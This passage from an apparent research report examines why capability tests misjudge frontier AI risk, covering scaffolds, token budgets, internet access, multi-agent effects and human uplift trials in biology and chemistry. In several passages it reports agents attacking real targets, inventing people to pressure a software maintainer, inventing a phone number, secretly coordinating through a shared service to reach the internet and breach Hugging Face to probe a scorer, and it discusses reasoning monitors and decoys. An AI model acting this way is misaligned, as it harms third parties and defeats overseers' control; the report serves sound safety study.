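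The formula also leaves out the size of each harm and treats s as fixed, although a patient attacker may get through where a casual one gives up. It also does not apply to a model that causes harm without anyone misusing it. In that case, the important parts of the context are the model's permissions and the people overseeing it.

### Errors in both directions

A test that ignores context can overstate the danger as well as understate it. Most obviously, people may fail at a task even with help from a model that succeeds at it in testing. They may ask the wrong questions, miss the model's mistakes, or lack the materials and skills for the steps that happen away from the computer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that automated laboratory tests often overestimate how useful AI systems are in practice. In one study it cites, an agent produced working code that still needed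 a lot of human effort before it could be used in a real project.

Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that automatic grading requires precisely specified tasks, and that developers can train models on tasks specified in the same way. A model may then become very good at tasks of that form without becoming as good at the messier work those tasks are meant to represent.

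The same authors also explain why benchmarks can understate what a model can do. An agent may fail because a website blocks bots or limits how many requests it can send. A person could remove the obstacle in a minute, but testers can't intervene by hand in hundreds of runs. Budgets also limit what testers can measure. In one experiment by an Anthropic researcher, agents built a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run, at a cost of about $20,000. Repeating such a test hundreds of times would cost millions of dollars, but a determined user needs the agents to succeed only once.

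Kapoor and colleagues tested what an agent could do in a real setting by asking it to write a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. This meant filling in Apple's forms, publishing a privacy policy and getting the app through review. The agent succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, after it lost track of where some login details were stored. It also invented a phone number for the review process. The experiment cost about $1,000, of which $25 went on development and nearly all the rest on checking whether Apple had finished its review. One success is little evidence of how often the agent would succeed again, but early warning depends on whether an agent can do something at all.

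A test can also understate the risk when harm comes from many harmless-looking requests. Developers test dangerous abilities on versions of the model that don't refuse, so the phishing example does not by itself undermine their estimates of capability. It casts more doubt on their estimates of how well the safeguards work, because the safeguards would have little to detect if attackers could get everything they needed through innocent-looking requests. In the invented example, the share of attempts getting through would then rise from 0.05 towards 1, and the expected harm from one in 20 years towards one a year. A developer that tested its safeguards only with openly dangerous requests would miss this.

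A test may have such errors, but that possibility does not show whether it overstates or understates the risk. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that benchmarks omitting tools, users, permissions and incentives create uncertainty but do not prove that a model has a dangerous hidden ability.

### The case for testing capability anyway

Defenders of thresholds can accept nearly all of this and still reply that capability sets an upper limit on risk. If a model cannot do something even when skilled testers give it good tools, plenty of time and no reason to refuse, it can't do it for a user with fewer advantages. In the formula, d is then zero or close to it, so the product stays small whatever the values of A and s. Ruling out a capability has been so valuable to developers because they can do it before they have settled on a product, without knowing who will use the model or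 how well the safeguards work.

How small d has to be still depends on the deployment. Suppose the testers in the earlier example can show only that a weaker model's d is below 0.001. With vetted access, that limits the extra harms to 0.0001 a year. With open access and no safeguards, the limit is 0.05, the same as for the stronger model behind working safeguards. So even a developer that relies on ruling out needs some idea of how many people might make an attempt.

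The context in which a model is used also changes after release, often within months, as when a company connects a chatbot to its users' email accounts. An assessment of the original deployment would reveal little about the new one, whereas evidence that the model lacks a dangerous ability could apply to both. Theft may change the context far more abruptly, because anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's access rules or monitoring. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the frameworks tie both the security of model weights and deployment measures to capability thresholds. Capability is a sensible basis for weight security because a thief gets the model without the rest of the deployed system.

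Another advantage is that a developer can set a capability threshold before it has a product to sell. The Frontier Model Forum argues in its February 2025 brief that without thresholds set in advance, decisions about safety measures may become more ad hoc. In the invented example, if a release depended on estimates of A and s, executives under pressure to launch could halve the expected harm by halving their guess at the number of attackers, and few outsiders could prove them wrong. A capability threshold leaves fewer numbers to argue over. The Forum would see promise in thresholds set directly on risk if reliable estimates existed, but there is too little historical data on AI, and its possible failures are too unfamiliar.

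Narayanan and Kapoor still support dangerous-capability testing. They think people can misuse any model, so testers should stop asking whether misuse is possible and instead use the tests as early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. Defenders could then prepare, for example, email scanners or ways to detect automated accounts.

### Where the defence fails

A test score sets an upper limit only if the testers get at least as much out of the model as anyone will later. Riegler and colleagues call a developer's capability evaluation a lower bound, because someone with a better scaffold, more computing power or a better idea may get more out of the model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, says elicitation should match the effort a motivated bad actor would make. It also acknowledges that a model's performance can always be improved,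 so it is never clear when testers have done enough.

Joshua Clymer, in Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* (2025), describes how a developer could make the limit more credible by replacing the people who might misuse the model with testers who are at least as dangerous, and seeing how far they get. This is plausible when the developer controls access and knows roughly who the users are. It is much less plausible for an open-weight model, because no team can stand in for "the entirety of the ML research community" over the following years. Clymer suggests that developers forecast improvements in elicitation and repeat their tests as conditions change. After a worrying result, a developer can tighten access to a model on its own servers, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

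Developers may also have mixed feelings about finding the best attack. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a company that builds a powerful hacking system around its own model may have to admit that it is selling something people can use for hacking and has no good way to stop them. They recommend that third parties lead such testing. OpenAI's public finding that GPT-6 Astra was Critical in cybersecurity suggests that companies sometimes report unwelcome results, although the finding did not stop the release.

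A developer that can't tell what others will get out of its model has a reason to restrict access to it. Riegler and colleagues acknowledge this, although they think governments rely too much on restricting individual models. They ask developers to publish capability results as lower bounds, state the test conditions, and do more elicitation before releasing weights, since developers can't control the model afterwards.

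The defence has a second limit, which careful elicitation cannot remove. It works only while the developer can argue that the model is incapable of causing the harm. Once the developer can no longer rule that capability out, the risk depends on the context in which the model is deployed. Anthropic has been in this position with known biological weapons since 2025, and OpenAI says it is there with cyberattacks. The Frontier Model Forum's June 2025 report describes a second threshold for such models, which concerns whether the developer can deploy them safely, given its safeguards and how well society could withstand an attack. At that stage a higher capability score adds little, and the developer needs evidence about who will have access and how many attempts at misuse will get past the safeguards.

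*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows what such evidence might look like for an imaginary developer. The developer first estimates the risk if it did not release the model, and then the risk from a version without safeguards. Next it pays testers to try to get help with dangerous requests, and records how long each success takes. If getting past the safeguards takes attackers more time than the model saves them, many should give up. The developer combines these results into an estimate of the remaining risk. It keeps testing after release, because more people will be looking for weaknesses, and aims to correct any problem within about a month, before the risk passes the developer's limit.

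Testing a model with its safeguards in place is much closer to measuring a deployed system than a capability score is. But it still relies on the testers being more capable than the novices who might misuse the model, on the testers' requests resembling real users' requests, and on the tested safeguards being no stronger than the ones in use.

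## How much do tools, permissions and other agents change what a model can do?

Training fixes a model's weights, but what the model can do depends on how people set it up. A developer or customer can put the same model in a better scaffold, give it internet access, more tools or more computing time, relax its restrictions, or run it alongside other agents. A test result can therefore go out of date even if the weights don't change.

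Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made this point early, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, and tried to measure the effect. They reviewed published work on tools, prompts, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several answers, and better data for a short round of extra training. To compare these improvements, they asked how much more computing power the original training would have needed to get the same result. If an improved model trained with computing power C does as well as an unimproved model trained with C′, the gain is C′/C.

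One example is Toolformer, a small model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. On some tests of facts and mathematics it beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much computing power to train. On those tests, the tools therefore helped as much as a more than 20-fold increase in training compute would have. Teaching the model to use them took about 0.1% as much computing power as its original training.

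Most of the gains that Davidson and colleagues estimated were above 5. The figures are rough because they rely on other people's experiments, and a calculator can make a model much better at arithmetic without making it much better at everything. Their more important point here is that only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model, but many people can afford to improve one, and some of them will try things that the developer did not.

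### Scaffolds and tools

More recent comparisons keep the model the same and change only the scaffold. The results in the table come from *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) and *SpatialBench* (2025), a benchmark in which agents analyse data on where molecules are located in biological tissue.

| Benchmark | Model | Lower-scoring scaffold | Higher-scoring scaffold |
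|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (software engineering) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.9% | 55.4% |
| SpatialBench (biology data) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.4% | 61.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (software engineering) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34% | 68% |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | GPT-5 Medium | 12% | 46% |

Six leading models scored within 4.9 percentage points of each other on SWE-bench Pro when they all used the same scaffold. Switching scaffolds changed Claude Opus 4.5's score by 9.5 points, about twice the gap between the best and worst of the six models.

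Zhang and colleagues were arguing for a position and picked striking cases. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found much smaller differences. Changing the scaffold moved a model's pass rate by at most 8 points, and only the largest gap was clearly more than chance. But the number of tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) needed to solve a task varied by up to a factor of 40. That could matter for misuse even at the same pass rate, since an attacker with a fixed budget could afford many more attempts if each used fewer tokens.

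It is also hard to predict which scaffold will suit a model. In *SciWorkBench* (2026), a test of scientific work, the same scaffold helped some models and hindered others. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how consistently models rank across scaffolds, and its estimates ranged from 0.15 on one benchmark to 0.85 on another, with wide margins of error. It also found that changing the scaffold can change which tasks a model solves without raising its total score. A developer that looked only at the total could miss that a model could now do a dangerous task.

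Adding a tool usually changes a model's performance less than replacing the whole scaffold does, and it can make performance worse. Zhang and colleagues report that a search assistant added just over 2 points on SWE-bench Pro. In another case they cite, the software company Vercel cut an agent's tools from 15 to 2, and the agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100%. Testers who give a model every tool they have may therefore underestimate what it can do.

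### Computing time

An agent works on a long task by reasoning, running commands, reading the results and trying again. Testers usually cap the number of tokens it can use. An agent that reaches the cap fails, even if it would have succeeded with more tokens.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *More compute, more capability* how the token cap affected results on short hacking exercises. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, one recent model had an 80% chance of completing exercises that take a skilled person about 40 minutes. With 50 million tokens, it had the same 80% chance on exercises that take about 4 hours. At the frontier, the same increase in the cap raised the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14. Progress also appeared faster at the higher cap, where the trend for models released over the past year was about 60% steeper.

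AISI got these gains with simple methods. In the accompanying study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models a basic scaffold and a large budget, summarised the models' earlier work when it grew too long, and let them submit answers repeatedly. They regard the results as a lower bound on what better elicitation could achieve. Newer models generally made better use of the large budgets, so tests with a budget cap that was adequate for last year's models may badly understate what this year's can do.

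In AISI's cyber tests, success rises by roughly the same amount each time the token budget doubles. Suppose each doubling adds 5 percentage points. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, a little over four doublings, would add about 22 points. Adding another 22 would require a budget of a billion tokens. Testers therefore have no obvious budget at which to stop. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found no plateau up to 100 million tokens, and gains of up to 59% between 10 million and 100 million. The person running the agent needed no particular technical skill to get those gains.

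The effect varies by task. AISI told the models in its hacking exercises whether they had succeeded, which is fairly realistic because attackers can often tell whether they have broken in. On HealthBench, a test of medical advice, every model's score levelled off within the usual budget. AISI thinks computing time helps most where an agent can check its own work. If so, it should matter less for biological weapons, where many of the important checks happen in a laboratory.

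The effect of more computing may also differ between attack and defence in cybersecurity. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that larger computing budgets raised agents' success on a set of attack exercises but did not meaningfully improve it on a defensive benchmark, in which agents had to investigate an intrusion. The paper's comparison rests on only one benchmark of each kind, so it is too early to say that cheaper computing favours attackers.

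### Internet access

Web access gives a model information that is not in its weights. A review by Davidson and colleagues found that teaching a model to browse improved its performance on one question-answering benchmark as much as increasing its training compute more than 13-fold would have. Web access also lets a model reach real people and organisations, as AISI discovered by accident.

In late July 2026, AISI ran a hacking exercise on simulated networks 122 times, using seven models. It gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real targets, spread over 10 of the runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. The other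 five models took none in 44 runs between them.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

Several features of the test made this more likely. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone. The exercise was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond the task. However, some agents did the same in runs where they had everything they needed. AISI can't say for certain when the agents understood that their targets were real.

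AISI did not compare these runs with others in which the agents were offline or the classifiers were on, so we can't tell how much internet access or disabling the classifiers contributed. But an equally persistent agent without an internet connection could have deceived only simulated people. AISI had judged the risk of open access acceptable for earlier models, and it admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

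### Other agents

A team of agents can do better or worse than a single agent. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2025) compared the two. According to the summary in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026), across 260 configurations teams tended to do better when the single agent solved less than about 45% of the tasks, and worse when it solved more.

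A developer trying to rule out a dangerous ability hopes to see a low score from a single agent, but that is also when teamwork between agents is most likely to help.

Researchers had designed the teams in those experiments, but in July 2026 agents at OpenAI formed a team that nobody had planned. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents have to exploit software flaws, and meant to keep them apart. Some of them found they could leave notes in an internal service that all the agents used to install software. They turned it into a message board, got onto the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

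OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research investigate the incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had taken part in the attack. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

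METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the benchmark scored them, and less to steal solutions. Many had been given tasks that were impossible because of faults in the benchmark. They had worked out how to produce the required answers by cheating, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198.

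Cooperation probably extended what the agents could do. METR judged that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability would probably not have reached, even with a very long time to work. Agents assigned one another jobs and shared tools and findings. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task, because the others could use the result. A lone agent could not have run such an experiment and then used the result.

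METR cautions that it is difficult to tell how hard the milestones were, and that some of the coordination may have distracted the agents from their goals. The agents never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period METR studied. METR also had to rely heavily on AI agents, which it calls often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. Nobody has rerun the tasks with the same agents properly isolated, so there is no measurement of how much the message board added. Still, a developer that tests agents only in isolation could easily miss abilities of this kind.

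The agents did not have to run at the same time to build on each other's work. On 19 July, agents using a different internal model found materials that the earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access to the software service. In AISI's tests, one agent also left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. More generally, people can misuse models in combination even if testers have judged each one safe on its own.

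### Fewer restrictions

OpenAI replied that the agents had been running without its products' safeguards. After the incident, it built a test of how often a model compromises outside infrastructure while working on ExploitGym tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that this rate can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with the company's production scaffold and system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's request). The experiments were preliminary, but the effect is far larger than any of the gains from scaffolds on ordinary benchmarks.

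The instructions change what the model tends to do but not what it is able to do, so a person who got around them would still have a model capable of the attack. The instructions offer more protection against a model that goes too far while trying to finish a legitimate task.

OpenAI believes, based on retrospective tests, that the production safeguards it had in July would have prevented the incident. It also says the monitoring system it was using by late August, which reads models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Both claims are plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI ran these tests after it knew what had happened, and a monitor that works well on a known incident may do worse on an unfamiliar one.

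The reply also does not explain why the safeguards were missing. OpenAI had deliberately turned some off to measure the model's full cyber abilities, but its monitoring of written reasoning did not cover these tests either. One of its teams had noticed both the message board and forbidden internet access in late May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company failed to act on several such signs. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported that the state sued in November, accusing OpenAI of knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards, and that the company said every major AI lab has identified the same challenge.

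Better training can make a model less dependent on the restrictions around it. OpenAI later planted decoy targets near the hardest ExploitGym tasks. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after the decoys in 56% of the tests, while GPT-6 Astra never did. This is encouraging, although a model might recognise a decoy.

### A test environment is also a deployment context

OpenAI and AISI were both testing whether models would be dangerous after release, and in both cases the danger arose during the test. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that Anthropic had also seen its models hack into real organisations during routine pre-release testing.

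A test has all the parts of a deployment context, including tools, permissions, safeguards and other people's systems nearby. OpenAI's test was in some ways riskier than its products because the company asked the agents to hack, gave some of them far more computing time than it offers customers, and ran them without its usual protections. The longer it let the agents work, the more likely they were to join the message board.

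If a framework requires safeguards only before public release, they would come too late for a test like this. Testers need to ask beforehand what the agents could reach if they ignored their instructions, and who would notice. AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each evaluation, and is adding monitoring that can block an agent while it works. It also checks more carefully that tasks can be solved in the intended way. OpenAI, which paused some training after the incident, now monitors the reasoning of its more capable models whenever it trains or tests them with tools.

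These precautions can make a test less informative. An agent that can reach only an approved list of websites is safer to test, but it may do worse than an attacker's agent with full internet access. A monitor that stops an agent at the first forbidden step prevents testers from seeing whether it would have completed the next one. AISI hopes to keep its tests realistic enough by building finer controls into its simulated networks. That seems right for most purposes, though someone has to build a substitute for each part of the internet that agents would otherwise use.

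### What testers can do

The most direct remedy is to test a model with the strongest set-up that someone could plausibly give it. This costs more, but a large developer can afford the computing. AISI ran each of the 71 tasks in its suite of short hacking exercises five times. At 50 million tokens a run, testing one model could use up to 17.75 billion tokens. At a hypothetical price of $1 per million tokens, that would cost $17,750, compared with less than $900 at the 2.5 million cap. Testing with three scaffolds would triple the cost.

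Expert time is likely to be a tighter limit, because people have to build the scaffolds, contain the agents and work out what they did. METR's six-day investigation of the Hugging Face incident relied on AI for much of the reading and used roughly $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models.

Testers can never be sure they have found the strongest set-up, so AISI is checking whether more tokens still let a model complete harder tasks, and is developing ways to forecast the results of large runs from small ones.

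Stating the set-up beside the score takes much less work. OpenAI did this for some of Astra's cyber results, noting that they reflected a special access programme and not the default product. McFadyen and colleagues want testers to also publish a curve of scores at different budgets. Zhang and colleagues recommend either using one declared scaffold for every model or testing several models in several scaffolds. The second option takes many more runs, since four models in four scaffolds make 16 combinations.

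*Agent Evaluation Reliability* suggests that testers who want to learn about the underlying model should try several scaffolds, while those interested in a particular product can treat its scaffold as part of what they are testing. A developer worried that its weights could be stolen would need to test several scaffolds, because it can't know which one a thief would use.

Companies may not want to publish everything. OpenAI removed some figures about the length of the agents' transcripts from METR's report to protect its intellectual property, although such details help outsiders judge how hard the agents had worked. Even with a complete description, readers would learn only what the testers tried, not how much a better tool would add.

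Developers have to test a model again when its tools change. Retesting after every small update would be impractical, so they need to decide in advance which changes are large enough to call for new tests. New access to the internet, passwords or other agents should probably count even if the model is the same, and so should a large increase in computing time. A short set of tests could then show whether a full round is worth running. Developers will still miss changes that customers make in their own software, and they may never learn of them if the model is open-weight.

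For this reason, Davidson and colleagues proposed starting protections early, with a safety buffer like the margin in an alert score. AISI's results suggest how large the buffer might have to be. Suppose a developer thinks a model would be dangerous if it could reliably complete four-hour hacking tasks, but tests it with only 2.5 million tokens. For the model whose horizon rose from 40 minutes to 4 hours with a larger token budget, the developer would have had to act at 40 minutes. That buffer allows only for the larger budget, not for better tools or other agents. A buffer that covered those too would catch many models that are not dangerous and might restrict their users unnecessarily.

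## How well do test scores predict what people achieve with a model?

People are also part of a model's deployment context, but most benchmarks don't include them. Researchers run uplift trials to measure what people achieve with a model.

An uplift trial works like a drug trial. Researchers recruit people roughly similar to those they worry about and randomly assign them to two groups. One group gets the model, and the other usually gets ordinary internet access without AI tools. Everyone attempts the same task, and graders score the results, ideally without knowing who had the model. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may be keener or more skilled than people who don't. It tends to spread such differences evenly across the groups, so if one group does much better, the model is the most likely reason.

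The verdict also depends on what the comparison group has. Suppose 10% of people complete a task with the internet alone, 25% with last year's model and 30% with a new one. The new model adds 20 percentage points over the internet alone, but only 5 over last year's model. The 20-point gain better reflects how much easier AI has made the task, while the 5-point gain better reflects what releasing the new model would add. Anthropic measures biological uplift against the tools of 2023, so its assessments can show large uplift from a new model that adds little to what people can already do with existing models.

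Giving people a single document may change how much a model helps them. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. The novices with AI did better on seven. On the eighth, the researchers gave everyone the key scientific paper, and the two groups scored about the same (0.53 with AI and 0.58 without). The researchers suspect that the paper contained what people would otherwise have needed a model to find. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the result is only suggestive.

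### Novices in a laboratory

Early trials found little uplift. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites an OpenAI trial with 100 participants, in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild improvement that could have been due to chance. It also cites an exercise in which the research institute RAND found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without a language model. Both studies tested written work, using models that are now several generations old.

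By early 2025, benchmark results looked more worrying. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post by Luca Righetti for METR (2026). After that result, Righetti helped the non-profit Active Site test whether such a model could help a novice do laboratory work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, in 39 sessions of four hours, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble rebuilding a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. One group of 77 had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet.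 The people who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

The researchers had decided in advance to judge the models by how many people completed the three central tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed them. The ratio of the two rates was 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

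The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that about 19% would succeed without AI and 40% with it. At the success rate they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial is good evidence against the very large effect they planned for, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

The participants with AI did better on some other measures. In the cell culture task, 69% of them succeeded, against 55% of those without AI, and they succeeded about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They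 devised this analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

Most experts had expected more participants to succeed. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people, including virologists, biosecurity experts and forecasters with strong records, to predict the result. The median prediction was that 27% would succeed with AI and 12% without. The 17 virologists were furthest off, at 40% and 30%, but that group is too small to show that virologists are worse at such predictions.

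After learning the results, the respondents lowered their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. They also said their estimate would roughly double if 25% of participants in a future laboratory trial succeeded with AI and 5% without it. The estimate would rise by less than the fivefold difference in success rates, presumably because an attacker would still face many obstacles that the trial leaves out.

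### Hands-on skill or bad advice?

One explanation for the weak result is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which a demonstration may convey better than text. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over time, the novices with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

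In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans went back to the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models, and found a cause other than hands-on skill (*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). They looked at how people chose materials for one of the central tasks, a decision made at a computer. The finding matters because better chatbots might make little difference if hands-on skill were the whole explanation.

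The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having chosen correctly, but many had asked for several options, only some of which were right. Rodriguez and colleagues looked at what people used in their last attempt and found that 27 had the wrong materials and another four had the right materials but the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded at the hands-on part, 12 (41%) did. Counting all 56 as able to succeed would give a success rate of 21%.

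The higher figure may overstate what the novices could do, since people who chose the right materials may also have been more careful in the lab. Still, much of the barrier was that the models gave wrong advice and the novices couldn't tell it was wrong. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. The trial may therefore be a poor guide to what novices could do with a current model.

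This also helps explain why the benchmarks were misleading. Experts write the questions in most biology benchmarks, using the right technical terms and including the facts a model needs. A novice may leave out an important detail without knowing it matters, then accept a wrong answer an expert would reject.

### Novices at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues, mostly from Scale AI and SecureBio, tested novices on tasks that involved no laboratory work. Ten people without a scientific background answered questions over two months, alternately with and without AI. Another 47 people, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, usually did one longer task each, with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks and could consult several models.

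The headline result, that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), is a ratio of odds. Adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, a factor of about three and a half. This is a large effect, but novices with AI still got most of the answers wrong. They beat experts on three of the four tests for which the researchers had expert scores, though the experts worked without AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes a question.

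The researchers also ran the models by themselves, with these results:

| Test | Novices with AI | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench (laboratory knowledge) | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Human pathogens | 41.3% | 41.1% on average |
| Humanity's Last Exam (difficult academic questions) | 27.8% | 10.7% on average, 21.1% for the best |

On the molecular biology test, the models alone scored almost twice as high as the novices using them, so someone who copied a good model's answers would have done better than the typical participant. Zhang, Knight and colleagues also found that people who deferred more to the models tended to do better. A developer that uses a model's score to estimate what novices will achieve with it could therefore overestimate their results considerably.

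The last row of the table shows the opposite pattern. The researchers suggest this is because working back and forth with a model is more valuable on open-ended questions. It may also be because some participants found the full questions for Humanity's Last Exam online, which led the researchers to stop collecting data on it early.

People may get more out of a model as they learn to use it. *Task Expansion with Generative AI* (Brosch, Langer and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 673 final-year IT apprentices in Germany. AI raised their performance by 26 to 31 percentage points on tasks beyond their training, and the gains were generally larger for those who knew more about AI. Active Site had given its participants four hours of training in using models, yet 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image, even though a model can sometimes spot a problem in a photograph. But the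 heaviest users in that trial did no better at cell culture than the lightest, so more use is not enough by itself.

### Planning an attack on paper

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a large trial at Amazon on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Most participants had taken some relevant college courses but had not finished a degree in the subject. They wrote plans for imaginary attacks, and experts who did not know which group had written each plan rated its accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success. The experts sometimes rated the model's instructions as equal to an expert's. But the researchers confirmed a material improvement over public tools only for radiological weapons, so good instructions did not reliably lead to better plans.

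Amazon separated two ways a model might help. Some participants wrote a plan from scratch with the model, and the researchers compared their plans with those of people who had only public tools. Others wrote a plan without the model on the first day and revised it with the model on the second.

The first comparison is a normal trial, but the second has no group that spent a second day revising a plan without the model. People usually improve a plan when they come back to it, so the researchers can't tell how much of any improvement came from the model rather than the extra day.

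### Trained scientists

Developers' thresholds for known weapons mostly concern novices, but Anthropic has also tested people with doctorates. For Claude Mythos Preview, it gave biologists without a background in weapons or defence 16 hours to write a full protocol for a difficult virology procedure that other scientists had already published. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any of which would make the whole procedure fail.

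The table gives the average number of failures. The last column, which is an illustration and not Anthropic's result, gives the chance that a protocol would have no critical failures if the 18 possible failures were equally likely and independent. For an average of f failures, that chance is (1 − f/18)^18.

| Who wrote the protocol | Number | Average critical failures | Illustrative chance of none |
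|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 | 0.1% |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 | 0.03% |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 | 0.7% |
| Mythos Preview alone, as an agent | 5 | 4.0 | 1% |
| Anthropic's alert level | – | 1.8 | 15% |

The group with Mythos Preview did significantly better than six biologists who had only the internet. Nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best attempt had two critical failures. As the last column suggests, people can make far fewer mistakes while their chance of complete success stays close to zero, and a further improvement of similar size can then raise that chance sharply. Measuring partial progress, which Active Site also saw, may therefore give earlier warning than counting complete successes.

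Two of the comparisons need careful interpretation because the trials were small. Biologists with Opus 4.6 had more critical failures than those with the older Opus 4.5, but the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three, and with ten people in each group the difference could easily be due to chance. The agent working alone did about as well as the biologists who had the same model, so the gap between model and user is not limited to novices. But Anthropic ran the agent only five times, and a biologist with a perfect protocol would still have difficult laboratory work to do.

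In a second trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic attack. The graders did not judge any plan to be both highly uplifted and likely to succeed. They noticed that the model sometimes elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it, which could waste an attacker's time.

For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic replaced the lone biologists with five teams, each made up of a biologist, someone with operational expertise and an experienced user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, but graders found critical gaps in every plan. There was no comparison group, so the reported uplift is the teams' opinion and was not measured. In a separate trial, seven chemists with the model did significantly better than three with only the internet.

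Anthropic's strongest sign that the model could substitute for scarce expertise came from a harmless exercise. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, designed ways to protect crops from an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist beat all the specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. The teams had 16 hours, and graders estimated that a strategy of this kind would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

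Anthropic took this to suggest that access to the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. The result fits that reading, but generalists could also have taken the top two places by luck if specialists had kept a modest advantage. If the two groups were equally good, generalists would take both places one time in five. Because all six teams had the model, Anthropic also cannot know how large the specialists' advantage on this task would have been without it.

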